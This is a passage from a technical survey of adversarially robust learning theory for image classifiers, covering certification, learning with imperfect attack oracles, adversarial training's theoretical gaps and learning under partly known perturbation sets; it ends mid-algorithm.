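Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it from samples. Suppose σ is 0.25 and all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. Then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified length is 0.95. With only 1,000 copies, the certified length would be 0.62.

To cover the whole 8-level ball, the certified Euclidean radius would have to be 1.74 for a 32 by 32 pixel image and 12.2 for a 224 by 224 one. Even if all 100,000 samples agreed, the larger image would require noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which would obscure almost all of the picture. Smoothing can certify useful Euclidean radii, but using it to cover the 8-level ball fails for large images.

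All of these certifiers need an explicit perturbation set. Reluplex takes linear constraints on the inputs, and the relaxation calculates each neuron's range from the norm ball. Montasser and colleagues note that smoothing requires a noise distribution chosen to suit the perturbation set, even at prediction time.

### Sets that nobody can write down

If U(x) is the set of pictures that people can't distinguish from x, no attack can reliably find an error in U(x) or confirm that there is none. An attack may return a picture that the classifier mislabels, but this counts as an error only if people can't distinguish the picture from x, and testing that can take hundreds of trials. An attacker can avoid these tests by searching only a norm ball small enough to lie inside U(x), but will miss any errors elsewhere in U(x).

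There is no procedure for confirming that a model is robust to all imperceptible changes. A verifier can't take "looks the same to a person" as a constraint, and there are too many candidate images for people to judge them all.

By the inclusion rule, a classifier that is robust over a larger, explicit set is also robust over any set of imperceptible changes inside it. But shifting a black-and-white edge by one pixel can change some pixels by the full range, so an ℓ∞ ball large enough to include that shift contains every possible image. Only a classifier that gives every image the same label can be robust over that ball. A better outer set might combine small pixel changes with small shifts and warps. Someone would still have to show that this set contains every imperceptible change, which a network verifier cannot prove because it depends on human vision.

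Montasser and colleagues reach the same conclusion about images "indistinguishable to the human eye". They say that no perfect attack oracle really exists for such a set, "but rather just approximations to it". Their theorems about perfect oracles therefore assume an oracle that isn't available for this set. They go on to study attackers that may miss errors.

### Learning when the robust loss can't be computed

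*On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) sets running time aside and is about whether some program always stops with the right answer. For digital images, such a program exists if there is an exact test for whether an image belongs to the perturbation set, because the program can run through every possible image of a given size, about 10^7398 of them for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The paper also covers infinite perturbation sets, where a program that tests the members one by one will eventually find an error if there is one, but will run forever if there is none. Even so, a learner doesn't always need the oracle's answer for every classifier.

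The robust loss can be impossible to compute even when it is easy to check whether an input belongs to a perturbation set. In one construction, the inputs form rows. Each row starts with a logical formula, followed by an endless list of all possible proofs. The formula's perturbation set contains the formula itself and every proof in its row that proves it. Each proof's perturbation set contains that proof and the formula at the start of its row. A program can check whether a given proof is valid, so it can decide membership.

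Suppose a classifier gives the formula in row i the label 1 and all the proofs in that row the label 0. If the formula's correct label is 1, the classifier's robust loss on it is 1 exactly when the formula has a proof. No program can decide for every formula whether it has a proof, so no program can compute the robust loss for every classifier in the class.

Learning is still possible. Each classifier in the class labels all rows before some row a as 1 and all rows after it as 0. Within row a, it labels the formula and the proofs up to some point as 1, and the rest as 0. A learner can consider only the classifiers that give each row a single label. Perturbations never leave a row, so they can't change the labels these classifiers give, and their robust loss equals their ordinary loss.

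We can ignore splitting classifiers because they do no better on row a than a classifier that labels the whole row 1. Every perturbation set in the row includes the formula, which a splitting classifier labels 1, so that classifier fails on every example in the row whose correct label is 0. A classifier that labels the whole row 1 fails only on those examples.

Conversely, the loss can be computable even when no algorithm can find the best classifier. In another construction, each row of points corresponds to a computer program. The perturbation set of a row's first point contains that point and every point k in the row for which the program is still running after k steps. Each classifier labels the points in one row as 1 up to some position j and all other points as 0.

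If the correct label of the first point is 1, running the program for j + 1 steps is enough to check whether a particular classifier is robust there, because it is robust if the program has stopped by then. But a robust classifier for this point exists in the class if and only if the program eventually stops. Deciding whether an arbitrary program stops is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves. A learner that tries larger and larger values of j will find a robust classifier if one exists, but it can't always tell when none exists.

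Gourdeau and colleagues showed that a robust empirical risk minimiser (RERM) can be computable for samples on which zero robust loss is possible, but not for samples in general. They also proved that a perfect attack oracle, which supplies answers that no program could compute, makes learning computable in the realizable setting. The proof assumes that the class has a computable online learner and that the sets of inputs on which perturbations change its classifiers' outputs have finite VC dimension.

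The construction with formulas and proofs suggests instead choosing among classifiers whose robustness is easy to establish. Networks with a known Lipschitz constant are a practical example. This restriction may reduce accuracy, though it doesn't in that construction, and the learner still needs an explicit norm to measure the changes.

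## What can an imperfect attack guarantee?

An attack that sometimes misses errors can't certify a classifier on any single picture. It can still show how often it is likely to succeed on new pictures, which supports several guarantees weaker than those for a perfect oracle.

### Error against a specific attack

Let A be an attack procedure, which may make random choices, and let A(h, (x, y)) be the altered input it produces when it attacks the classifier h at the labelled example (x, y). Montasser and colleagues define the error of h against A as

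$$\mathrm{err}_A(h) = \Pr\big[h\big(A(h,(x,y))\big) \neq y\big],$$

where the probability covers both the draw of the example and the random choices of the attack. Robust risk counts an example as a failure if U(x) contains any error, whereas err_A counts it only if A finds one. Take the five points on the line again, with the threshold at 4.5 and a radius of 2. An attack that always shifts a point 2 to the right fools the classifier at the point 4 but misses the errors to the left of 6. Its err_A is 0.2, while the robust risk is 0.4.

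The attack's miss rate links the two quantities. Suppose that whenever U(x) contains an error, A finds one with probability at least 1 − g. Then A succeeds on at least a fraction 1 − g of the examples that count towards the robust risk. So err_A(h) ≥ (1 − g)R_U(h), and therefore

$$R_U(h) \le \frac{\mathrm{err}_A(h)}{1-g}.$$

This bound is a short derivation from the definitions, not a theorem from the 2021 paper. It depends heavily on g. In the previous section's flat-score example, projected gradient descent (PGD) with one random start finds the error 5% of the time, so g is 0.95. An err_A of 1% would then allow a robust risk as high as 20%. With 14 random starts, g falls to 0.49, and the same err_A would imply a robust risk of at most 2%.

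Measuring g requires knowing which examples have errors that the attack missed, which a perfect oracle would reveal. For an explicit set such as a norm ball, a certifier gives partial information. In the earlier example, an attack succeeded on 300 of 1,000 images and a certifier proved robustness on 500. At most 500 images therefore have errors, so the attack found at least 60% of them and g is at most 0.4. But the certificate already shows that the robust risk is at most 50%, and putting this bound on g into the formula gives the same number.

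A better attack can show that g is larger than people thought. The new attacks of Scionis and colleagues lowered an ImageNet network's accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%, which showed that AutoAttack's g on that network was at least 5.7%. Nobody can measure g for the set of changes people can't see, because that set has no certifier.

The miss rate g also depends on the classifier. Suppose that training against A reduces err_A from 40% to 4%. If g rises from 0.2 to 0.92 over the same training, the robust risk stays at 50%. The training has only moved the errors to places where A doesn't find them, as happened with the broken defences that masked their gradients.

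### Learning from every successful attack

A developer who can keep updating a classifier after release can get a guarantee that doesn't involve g. Montasser and colleagues model this as a series of rounds:

1. The attacker receives a new example (x, y) from the data distribution and knows the current classifier.
2. The attacker chooses an altered version z from U(x).
3. The learner sees only z and predicts its label.
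4. The learner then finds out the correct label y and updates the classifier if the prediction was wrong.

If the learner uses Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm, the total number of successful attacks is at most lit(H), the Littlestone dimension of the class. The same proof limits CycleRobust's corrections. The bound holds however weak or strong the attacker is, even if it changes methods halfway through or adapts to each update.

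The earlier example with 1,024 thresholds shows that the bound limits the error against a particular attacker but not the robust risk. The point 200 has label 1, the point 500 has label 0, and each can move by up to 140. Suppose an attacker tries only shifts of up to 20. Against the halving learner's initial threshold of 512, this attacker succeeds once, by presenting 512 as an alteration of 500. The learner then moves its threshold to 256, and the attacker never succeeds again. But the classifier still mislabels every input from 257 to 340, all of which lie in the perturbation set of 200. If the two points are equally likely, the error against this attacker is 0 and the robust risk is 0.5.

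If a stronger attacker arrives a year later and uses the full range of 140, the learner makes three more mistakes, at 257, 384 and 321, before it settles on the robust threshold of 352. That makes four mistakes in total, within the bound of 10. The theorem therefore limits how many attacks succeed but not when they succeed, and a long period without mistakes may only mean that no strong attacker has tried yet.

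The guarantee requires someone to reveal the correct label after an attack. Montasser and colleagues suggest that this can be realistic when people can recognise attacks in hindsight and the classifier runs on a central server, or when the developer can send updates to users' devices. A spam filter comes close to meeting this requirement because recipients report the messages that get through. If nobody ever questions a forged document, the learner doesn't receive the correct label and can't learn from the attack.

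The bound also assumes that some classifier in H has zero robust risk. If none does, the corrections can eventually contradict every classifier in the class. Montasser and colleagues left this agnostic case open. The bound also requires each z to lie in U(x), so for an abstract set, someone has to reject any alteration that changes what x shows before the learner updates on it.

No learner can do much better on thresholds. The same hidden dividing point used to prove the lower bound on oracle queries also gives an attacker who succeeds at least about five times against any learner of the 1,024 thresholds, even if the learner knows the data distribution perfectly. For other classes, the known lower bound is far smaller, and collecting more unattacked examples might reduce the number of successful attacks.

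### Releasing a classifier that has survived

Many developers need to finish training before anyone outside can attack the classifier. Montasser and colleagues adapt the same online learner to this case with the longest-survivor technique, which Gallant introduced in 1986. The developer takes a new training example, uses A to attack the current classifier on that example, and updates the classifier if the attack succeeds. Once a classifier survives enough attacks in a row, the developer stops training and releases it.

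Suppose that the Littlestone dimension is 10 and the developer wants err_A to be at most 1%, with a failure probability of at most 5%. The online learner makes at most 10 mistakes and changes only after a mistake, so it produces at most 11 classifiers. A classifier whose error against A exceeds 1% survives k new attacks in a row with probability at most 0.99^k, which is below e^(−0.01k). The probability that any of the 11 classifiers survives by luck is therefore at most 11e^(−0.01k). Setting this to 0.05 gives

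$$k = \frac{\ln(11/0.05)}{0.01} \approx 540.$$

At most 10 attacks can succeed, each after up to 539 failures, and the last classifier has to withstand 540 attacks. The procedure therefore needs at most 11 × 540 = 5,940 calls to the attack, each on a new example. In general, the number of calls and the number of examples are both on the order of lit(H) log(lit(H)/δ)/ε.

The guarantee holds even if the attack A is random and misses most errors, because it concerns only A. It doesn't limit what another attack could find, even one that searches the same perturbation set with more steps. For example, if an attack always returns the original input, err_A equals the ordinary error rate, and a classifier with no robustness can survive 540 such attacks. Similarly, the attacker who shifts points by at most 20 would approve the threshold of 256, even though its robust risk is 0.5.

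The guarantee also assumes that A doesn't change. If an attacker adapts their attack after the release, it is no longer A and the guarantee doesn't cover it. Developers can cover several known attacks by combining them into one that runs them all and succeeds if any of them does. They can also rerun the procedure when a new attack appears, and Montasser and colleagues point out that this gives a generic way to turn any new attack into a defence. This may make a defence faster to develop, but the defence always comes after the attack.

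The published theorem assumes only that some classifier in H has zero error against A, but its proof uses, and needs, the stronger assumption that some classifier has zero robust risk. A classifier might have zero error against A only because A fails to find the alterations it gets wrong. Attacks on the other classifiers could then find those alterations, and the limit of lit(H) mistakes would no longer follow.

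### Why perfect-oracle sample bounds don't carry over

With a perfect oracle, learners can succeed with a number of examples that depends on the VC dimension and its dual but not on the Littlestone dimension. Montasser and colleagues say that their method for this fails with an imperfect attack. A perfect oracle's report of "robust" covers all of U(x), but an imperfect attack's failure shows only that one search against one classifier found nothing, and the attack will search a combination of classifiers differently.

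The bagging proof assumes that a voter can get an alteration z wrong only if its subsample omitted the original example. This assumption can fail with an imperfect attack, because a voter may have trained on the example and still get z wrong if the attack never produced z. There is then no useful limit on the fraction of voters that z can fool.

Reusing training examples also becomes risky when the attack is random. An attack that fails once may succeed on a later try against the same picture and classifier, so a single pass over the sample with no successful attacks is weaker evidence than it would be with a perfect oracle. The longest-survivor method avoids both problems by testing a single classifier on new examples, but it needs more examples as the Littlestone dimension grows.

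### Adversarial training with an inexact search

Adversarial training adjusts the classifier slightly after every batch of attacked images, without waiting for a long run of failures. In 2021 it still had no comparable guarantee for new examples. Optimisation theory provides a more limited guarantee by bounding how closely training approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the network's parameters no longer lower its loss on the training data.

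Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure how much an attack has left undone. If the attack has reached the point z, L is the loss and B(x) is the norm ball, their measure is

$$c(z) = \max_{z' \in B(x)} \langle z' - z,\; \nabla_z L(z)\rangle.$$

The value c is the extra loss the attack would gain by moving from its current point z to the best point in the ball if the slope stayed constant. For example, with a single input value between −1 and 1 and a slope of 2, c is 1 at z = 0.5 and 0 at z = 1.

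Suppose that every attack during training brings c down to at most κ. Wang and colleagues prove that over T training steps, the average squared length of the gradient of the robust training loss is at most

$$4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{C\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2K^2\kappa}{\mu}.$$

Here σ measures the noise from training on small batches, Δ is how far the initial loss lies above its minimum, and C describes how quickly the gradients change. K measures how much the gradient for the parameters changes when the input changes, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves downwards around its peak inside the ball. Training four times as long halves the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Only a more thorough attack, with a smaller κ, reduces the second term. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) reaches a similar result, with an error term due to the attack's finite number of steps.

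The assumption behind μ is strong, because the loss must be strongly concave over the whole ball, like a single rounded hill, so that following the slope always leads to the highest point. Attacks miss errors mainly when the loss isn't shaped like this. In the flat example, PGD started at 0 finds a gradient of zero, so c is 0 and the attack counts as perfectly finished, although an error lies beyond 0.95. κ therefore measures only how well the attack has climbed the hill it is on, so it can't replace g. Wang and colleagues also bound only the gradient of a training loss, which doesn't show that the loss is small or that the network will be robust on new images.

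In their experiments, a more thorough attack did not always train a more robust network. A CIFAR-10 network became more robust when they used a crude one-step attack for the first 20 of 120 passes over the data, instead of using PGD throughout. They then designed a schedule that gradually lowers the permitted value of c to zero. With a large network, it gave 48.70% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Under C&W, an attack with a different objective, the gain was only about half a point, from 46.8% to 47.27%. A gain against one attack may therefore overstate the gain in robustness.

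### The flaw in the appeal to Danskin's theorem

Even an attack that always finds the worst alteration can mislead adversarial training. The usual justification for the method cites a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s about minimising a maximum. Let θ be the network's parameters and φ(θ) the largest loss over the perturbation set. If the loss is smooth enough, then when θ moves in a direction d, φ changes at the rate

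$$\max_{z^* \in S(\theta)} \langle \nabla_\theta L(\theta, z^*),\; d\rangle,$$

where S(θ) is the set of all alterations that reach the largest loss. A direction is therefore certain to lower φ only if it lowers the loss at every one of these alterations.

Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that a single worst alteration is enough. According to their corollary, moving against the gradient at any worst alteration lowers the robust loss φ, provided that gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which this step raises φ, however small the learning rate.

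A simple case shows how. Suppose a network has two parameters, u and v, both currently 0, and an image has two worst alterations with the losses

$$L_1 = 1 + 2u + v, \qquad L_2 = 1 - u + v.$$

The gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 1), and the robust loss is the larger of the two losses. The table shows the effect of a step with a learning rate of 0.1:

| Gradient used | New u, v | L₁ | L₂ | Robust loss |
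|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From L₁ only | −0.2, −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| From L₂ only | 0.1, −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| One third from L₁, two thirds from L₂ | 0, −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Training on either alteration alone makes the network more vulnerable to the other. The weighted average of the gradients is (0, 1), and a step against it lowers both losses. Latorre and colleagues use this idea in Danskin's Descent Direction. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method collects several adversarial examples for each image and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients. The set of worst alterations can be infinite, so a finite collection only approximates the right direction.

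The flaw matters less for some problems. The corollary is correct if there is only one worst alteration. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the gradient at one worst alteration is a subgradient, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes in its statement of the theorem. Subgradient steps of shrinking size can reach the minimum of a convex function even though some steps increase its value. The loss of a neural network isn't convex in its parameters, so this argument doesn't apply to deep learning.

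An inexact search adds a separate difficulty, because Danskin's theorem concerns the true maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when PGD solves the inner problem only approximately. Mądry and colleagues had suggested applying it to a smaller set in which the alteration PGD found is the worst. The step would then make progress against attacks within that set, but this would guarantee little against attacks elsewhere in the ball. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* adds that an alteration short of the maximum can give the parameters a gradient of exactly zero, so that training stops although the robust loss could still fall.

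Practice doesn't follow the theory closely. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that their directions raised robustness faster than PGD's early in training and were more stable. But PGD training gave better results on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common way to rescale the values inside a network. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain this.

Adversarial training doesn't always work in simple models either. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, treat training as a game in which the attacker and the classifier take turns making their best response to each other. They prove that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier and a simple model of the data, although the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust.

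### Certifying a classifier through queries alone

Someone who buys a classifier may not be able to inspect its weights. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies a user who can only submit inputs and read the labels. The user knows the perturbation set and the kind of classifier, and wants to estimate its robust risk on their own data. Estimating ordinary error takes one query per example, but estimating robust loss may take many more.

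If the classifier is a threshold on the real line, two queries, one at each end of the interval U(x), show whether it makes an error anywhere in U(x). A user can therefore estimate the robust risk to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, by testing 738 random examples with 1,476 queries. But if the classifier may label a single real number 1 and all others 0, no finite number of queries can rule out an error in an interval of points whose correct label is 0, because the number labeled 1 may be one the user has not queried.

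Ashtiani and colleagues define a witness set as the points that settle the question, and prove that suitable witness sets make certification possible with finitely many queries. They also consider a more tolerant kind of certification, which is possible for more classes but still impossible for some simple ones.

They connect this to learning through the number of queries an attack needs. They prove that robust learning needs relatively few examples if there is an attack that never misses an error and makes few queries to the classifier, and if a small part of any sample is enough to reconstruct a classifier in H that fits the rest. Roughly speaking, an attack that needs only a few labels to find an error or rule one out reduces a huge set U(x) to a few points that matter.

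This improved on the sample bounds known at the time, but the bagging theorems of 2026 need no such condition on the attack. The work on certification is still useful because it identifies when an outsider can check a finished classifier without seeing inside it.

### Asking about the neighbourhood of an example

A learner might also use queries to get information about the correct labels near its training examples. In 2022, Gourdeau, Kanade, Kwiatkowska and Worrell studied two kinds of query using the error-region definition, which compares the prediction on an altered input with that input's own correct label.

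A local membership query asks for the correct label of a chosen point near a training example. For images, this would mean showing a person an altered picture and asking what it shows. These queries can be uninformative. Suppose that the correct label of a random string of bits is 1 only when 20 particular bits are all 1. Only about 0.13% of random strings are within three bit flips of a string with label 1. For nearly every training example, queries within that distance therefore all return 0, and the learner can't use them to tell which 20 bits matter. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, for rules of this type and uniformly random strings, local membership queries don't let a learner efficiently become robust to more flipped bits.

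A local equivalence query checks whether the classifier agrees with the correct labels everywhere within a given distance of a training example, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't. This amounts to a perfect attack oracle for a ball of that radius. If the radius equals the attacker's, an online learner can use the counterexamples to reach zero robust loss on the sample. If the radius is any smaller, learning without assumptions about the data distribution is impossible for many classes. The learner can't find out about errors beyond the radius, as with the attacker who shifted points by only 20.

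Limiting the attacker's precision helps with classes whose Littlestone dimension is infinite, such as thresholds between 0 and 1. If the attacker can use only multiples of 1/1,024, all thresholds between two neighbouring multiples behave identically, and about 10 corrections are enough. Gourdeau and colleagues obtained guarantees of this kind for linear classifiers with real-valued inputs. The assumption suits digital images, whose pixel values are discrete.

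### From all perturbations to most

Another way to make robustness testable is to allow the classifier a small share of errors. This requires a probability distribution Q_x over U(x), such as uniform noise within a norm ball. A classifier is then robust at (x, y) up to a tolerance ρ if

$$\Pr_{z \sim Q_x}[h(z) \neq y] \le \rho.$$

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) has a chapter on this kind of probabilistic robustness, which it presents as a balance between average and worst-case performance. With ρ = 0, the condition still allows errors, but only if their total probability under Q_x is zero.

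Sampling can test the condition without gradients or proofs. If a draw from Q_x has a probability greater than ρ of being an error, the chance that n independent draws contain no errors is below (1 − ρ)^n. For a tolerance of ρ = 1%, 299 draws without an error give 95% confidence that the error probability is at most 1%. For a tolerance of one in a million, the same confidence requires about 3 million draws without an error.

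Random sampling is therefore an imperfect attack with a known miss rate, provided that only examples beyond the tolerance count as failures. Let R_ρ(h) be the probability that a random example has more than a share ρ of errors, and let A draw n alterations and return an error if it finds one. The earlier derivation gives

$$R_\rho(h) \le \frac{\mathrm{err}_A(h)}{1-(1-\rho)^n}.$$

With ρ = 1%, n = 299 and err_A = 2%, R_ρ is at most about 2.1%. This bound no longer depends on the unknown g because R_ρ excludes rare errors.

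An attacker looks for those errors. In the example where an error required ten input values to all exceed 0.9, errors made up about one in ten trillion of the perturbation set. Such a classifier would pass any practical sampling test, but an attacker who could read its weights might find an error immediately. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, heavy noise likewise did less harm than much smaller adversarial changes.

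Probabilistic robustness protects against accidents and against attackers who choose alterations at random. If an example meets a tolerance of one in a million, 1,000 random draws from Q_x have at most a 0.1% chance of fooling the classifier at least once. An attacker who samples from another distribution can raise this chance to at most 10% if no alteration is more than 100 times as likely under that distribution as under Q_x. These limits don't apply to an attacker who already knows an alteration that fools the classifier and uses it.

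For changes people can't see, the choice of Q_x is a convention, as is the choice of test. Independent noise on each pixel would almost never shift an edge by one pixel, so if Q_x consists of such noise, a classifier can misclassify every picture with such a shift and still pass.

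## What can be learned when the set is only partly known?

A developer may know something about the perturbation set without knowing it exactly. For example, they may believe the allowed changes form a norm ball but be unsure of its radius. Lechner and colleagues model this by giving the learner a class of candidate perturbation maps that includes the true one. The learner has to do well on the true map without being told which candidate it is. The class can range from a single candidate, which means the set is known exactly, to every possible map, which means nothing is known about it.

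### The largest radius that fits

Some classes of candidates have a natural order from smaller to larger. For a given class H of classifiers, Lechner and colleagues rank candidate U below candidate V if, for every h in H and every input x,

$$h \text{ changes its label within } U(x) \;\Longrightarrow\; h \text{ changes its label within } V(x).$$

Balls of increasing radius satisfy this, because each contains the one before. The sets don't have to be nested, though. If a threshold classifier changes its label within the interval from x − 1 to x + 1, it also does so within {x − 2, x, x + 2}, so this three-point set ranks above the interval without containing it. A class of candidates is totally ordered if every pair of its members can be ranked this way.

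In the realizable case, the learner can choose the largest candidate for which some classifier in H makes no robust errors on the training sample. In the earlier training sample, 200 has label 1 and 500 has label 0. Suppose U(x) contains every whole number within some unknown radius of x. At a radius of 149, U(200) ends at 349 and U(500) begins at 351, so a threshold at 349 or 350 is robust. At a radius of 150, both sets contain 350, so no threshold is robust and the learner chooses 149.

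Realizability means that some threshold is robust at the true radius, so the true radius can't be larger than 149. By the inclusion rule, a threshold that is robust at 149 is therefore also robust at the true radius. CycleRobust needed eight oracle queries on this sample, while this method needs none. For linear classifiers and Euclidean balls, the same method gives the classifier with the widest margin between the two classes.

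Like RERM, this rule can fail on new examples, so Lechner and colleagues apply it to many small subsamples and combine the resulting classifiers by vote. They prove that this works for every totally ordered class of candidates and every H of finite VC dimension d, using on the order of d·2^d·log(1/δ)/ε examples.

The bagging theorems of 2026 probably reduce this to a number proportional to d. Their proof requires each voter to be robustly correct on its training examples, and the largest-fit rule guarantees this for the true set.

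With a finite ordered list of candidates, the learner can find the largest one that fits by binary search, running RERM once at each step. For 256 possible radii, this takes about eight runs. The learner doesn't need to know the radius in advance, but each run still requires an exact search over an explicit set, in this case a ball.

### When no classifier fits perfectly

The largest-fit rule can fail in the agnostic setting, because the true set may be one that no classifier fits. Lechner and colleagues give an example with three inputs, A, B and C. A quarter of all examples are A with label 1, and the rest are C with label 0. B occurs only as an altered input. The smaller candidate set allows only A to be altered into B, while the larger one allows both A and C.

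Suppose a classifier labels A and C correctly. Its robust risk then depends on its label for B:

| Label for B | Robust risk if only A can become B | Robust risk if A and C can become B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best label for B is 1 under the smaller candidate and 0 under the larger one. The training data look the same in both cases, so the learner can't determine which label to choose, however much data it has. If the problem were realizable, the learner could rule out the larger candidate, because every classifier has nonzero robust risk under it.

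A perfect attack oracle solves this. The learner can query the oracle with the example C and a classifier that labels B as 1. The oracle returns B if C can be perturbed into B, and "robust" otherwise.

For larger problems, Lechner and colleagues use the order of the candidates to save queries:

1. List every subset of the training sample that some classifier fits robustly under at least one candidate.
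2. For each subset, find the largest candidate that fits and a classifier that fits it.
3. Sort the subsets by the size of that candidate.
4. Use binary search to find where the subsets that fit under the true set begin. To test a subset, ask the oracle whether its classifier is robust on every example in it.
5. Among the subsets from that point on, take the one with the most examples and run the realizable learner on it.

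In step 4, the classifier passes if and only if the true set is no larger than the subset's candidate. The "only if" holds because a pass means that the true set fits the subset, so it can't be larger than the largest candidate that fits.

A sample of 100 examples has up to 2^100 subsets, but binary search needs only about 100 tests of at most 100 queries each, or at most about 10,000 queries in total. The learner still has to process all the subsets, which is infeasible, so the result shows that few queries are enough without giving a practical algorithm. It also covers thresholds on the real line, which no learner can handle with a finite number of queries if the perturbation set can take any form.

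### Several families of sets

A developer may not know which norm to use either. Balls from different norms aren't always nested, because a small ℓ∞ ball allows faint changes to every pixel, while a small ℓ₀ ball allows a large change to one pixel. But the balls of any one norm are nested as the radius grows, so the ℓ₀, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ balls together form a union of four ordered families.

In the realizable case, the learner can apply the largest-fit method to each of the four families. One of the four classifiers has low robust risk, because one of the families contains the true set. The learner can identify that classifier by querying the oracle about all four on new examples. About 1,000 examples and 4,000 queries are enough to estimate the four robust risks to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Lechner and colleagues use an existing agnostic learner for this step, and their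 number of queries doesn't depend on the VC dimension either.

Without an attack oracle, learning can be impossible even when there are only two possible perturbation families. Suppose that half of all examples are the point −3 with label 1 and half are the point 3 with label 0. Points on one side of zero can move by up to 3.9 and points on the other side by up to 1.95, but the learner doesn't know which side has the larger limit. If the left point can move farther, a robust threshold must lie between 0.9 and 1.05. If the right point can move farther, the threshold must lie between −1.05 and −0.9. The training data are identical in both cases, and a threshold that is robust in one case has a robust risk of 0.5 in the other.

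### Two unknown radii

Even a perfect oracle isn't enough if the two sides have separate unknown radii. Suppose the point −3 can move by less than a and the point 3 by less than b. Many pairs of radii can't be ranked. For example, a = 2 and b = 4 allows more movement on the left than a = 1 and b = 5, but less on the right.

The hard case is a + b = 6, where the two perturbation sets meet at −3 + a. The left set contains the points just below −3 + a and the right set contains those just above it, so only a threshold at exactly −3 + a has zero robust risk. Any other threshold mislabels part of one set and has a robust risk of at least 0.5.

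The meeting point can be any real number between −3 and 3. As in the earlier proof with a hidden dividing point, the oracle can answer so that each query cuts the remaining range by little more than half. After 20 queries, the learner can locate the meeting point to within about 0.000006, but its robust risk can still be 0.5.

A known gap between the sets would remove the difficulty here too. If the learner knew that a + b was at most 5.9, it would find a robust threshold after about six halvings.

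### Abstaining where classifiers disagree

Learning becomes possible again if the classifier may answer "don't know" on altered inputs. Lechner and colleagues define an abstention loss that is 1 in two cases and 0 otherwise:

- The classifier doesn't give the unaltered input x its correct label, either because it gives the wrong one or because it abstains.
- The classifier gives a wrong label to some z in U(x).

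Abstaining on an altered input therefore costs nothing.

In the example with two radii, the learner trains two thresholds. For the first, it assumes that only the left point can move and picks the largest threshold that fits, just below 3. For the second, it assumes that only the right point can move, which gives −3. The combined classifier answers only where the two agree, so it returns 1 for inputs up to −3, 0 for inputs from about 3 upwards, and "don't know" in between.

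This classifier has an abstention loss of 0 whenever a + b is at most 6, and the learner can find it without an oracle. But an attacker can make it abstain by moving −3 to −2.99. This may be acceptable if "don't know" sends a document to a human reviewer, but if the system has to act immediately, the attacker has still stopped it from working.

The same idea works for any union of k ordered families in the realizable case. The learner trains one classifier per family and outputs a label only when all k agree. The classifier for the family that contains the true set is rarely wrong anywhere in that set, and the combined classifier can give a wrong label only where that classifier does.

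The combined classifier must also rarely abstain on unaltered inputs, so the individual classifiers must rarely disagree on them. Lechner and colleagues ensure this by training each classifier to a robust risk of at most ε/(2k² + 1). For four families and an overall target of 5%, each classifier's robust risk can be at most about 0.15%.

For some classes of classifiers, the learner doesn't need to know anything about the perturbation set. It considers every classifier in H that fits the unaltered training examples and answers only where they all agree. In the realizable case, the truly robust classifier is one of them, so any answer the learner gives matches that classifier's label. If the classifiers are thresholds on a line and there are 99 training examples, the learner abstains only between the two neighbouring examples with different labels. That gap contains about 2% of unaltered inputs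 on average.

The disagreement coefficient, θ, determines whether this works for other classes. It is defined using the classifiers that differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of inputs. θ is the smallest number such that, for every r, the inputs on which any of these classifiers disagree make up at most a fraction θr of all inputs. For thresholds, θ is at most 2, because these classifiers can disagree only on the inputs closest to the best threshold, which make up at most a fraction r on each side.

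The method gives no useful guarantee if θ is infinite, as it can be for classifiers that label an interval 1 and everything outside it 0. If every training example has the label 0, a short interval of 1s could lie anywhere between the examples, so the learner has to abstain on every input it hasn't seen.

### Comparing the learner with a larger radius

Another way to deal with an uncertain radius is to ask for slightly less. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, argue that researchers choose the exact radius somewhat arbitrarily, so it makes little sense to demand the best possible result at exactly that radius. They test the learner at radius r but compare it with the best classifier at radius (1 + γ)r, where γ is the tolerance. If R_r is the robust risk at radius r, the learner's classifier ĥ has to satisfy

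$$R_r(\hat h) \le \min_{h \in H} R_{(1+\gamma)r}(h) + \varepsilon.$$

How much tolerance can increase the risk depends on how much higher the best possible risk is at the larger radius. For the five points on the line, a threshold at 5 has zero robust risk at a radius of 0.9. With a tolerance of 25%, the comparison radius is 1.125, where the perturbation sets of 4 and 6 overlap and the best possible risk is 0.2. A tolerant learner may therefore return a classifier with a risk of 0.2 at radius 0.9, although one with zero risk exists. With a tolerance of 10%, the comparison radius is 0.99 and the best possible risk is still 0.

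Tolerance allows much simpler algorithms than boosting or bagging. In the realizable case, the algorithm in Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, has two steps:

1. Run RERM once on the training sample, using the larger radius (1 + γ)r.
2. Classify each new input z by taking the majority of that classifier's labels within a distance γr of z.

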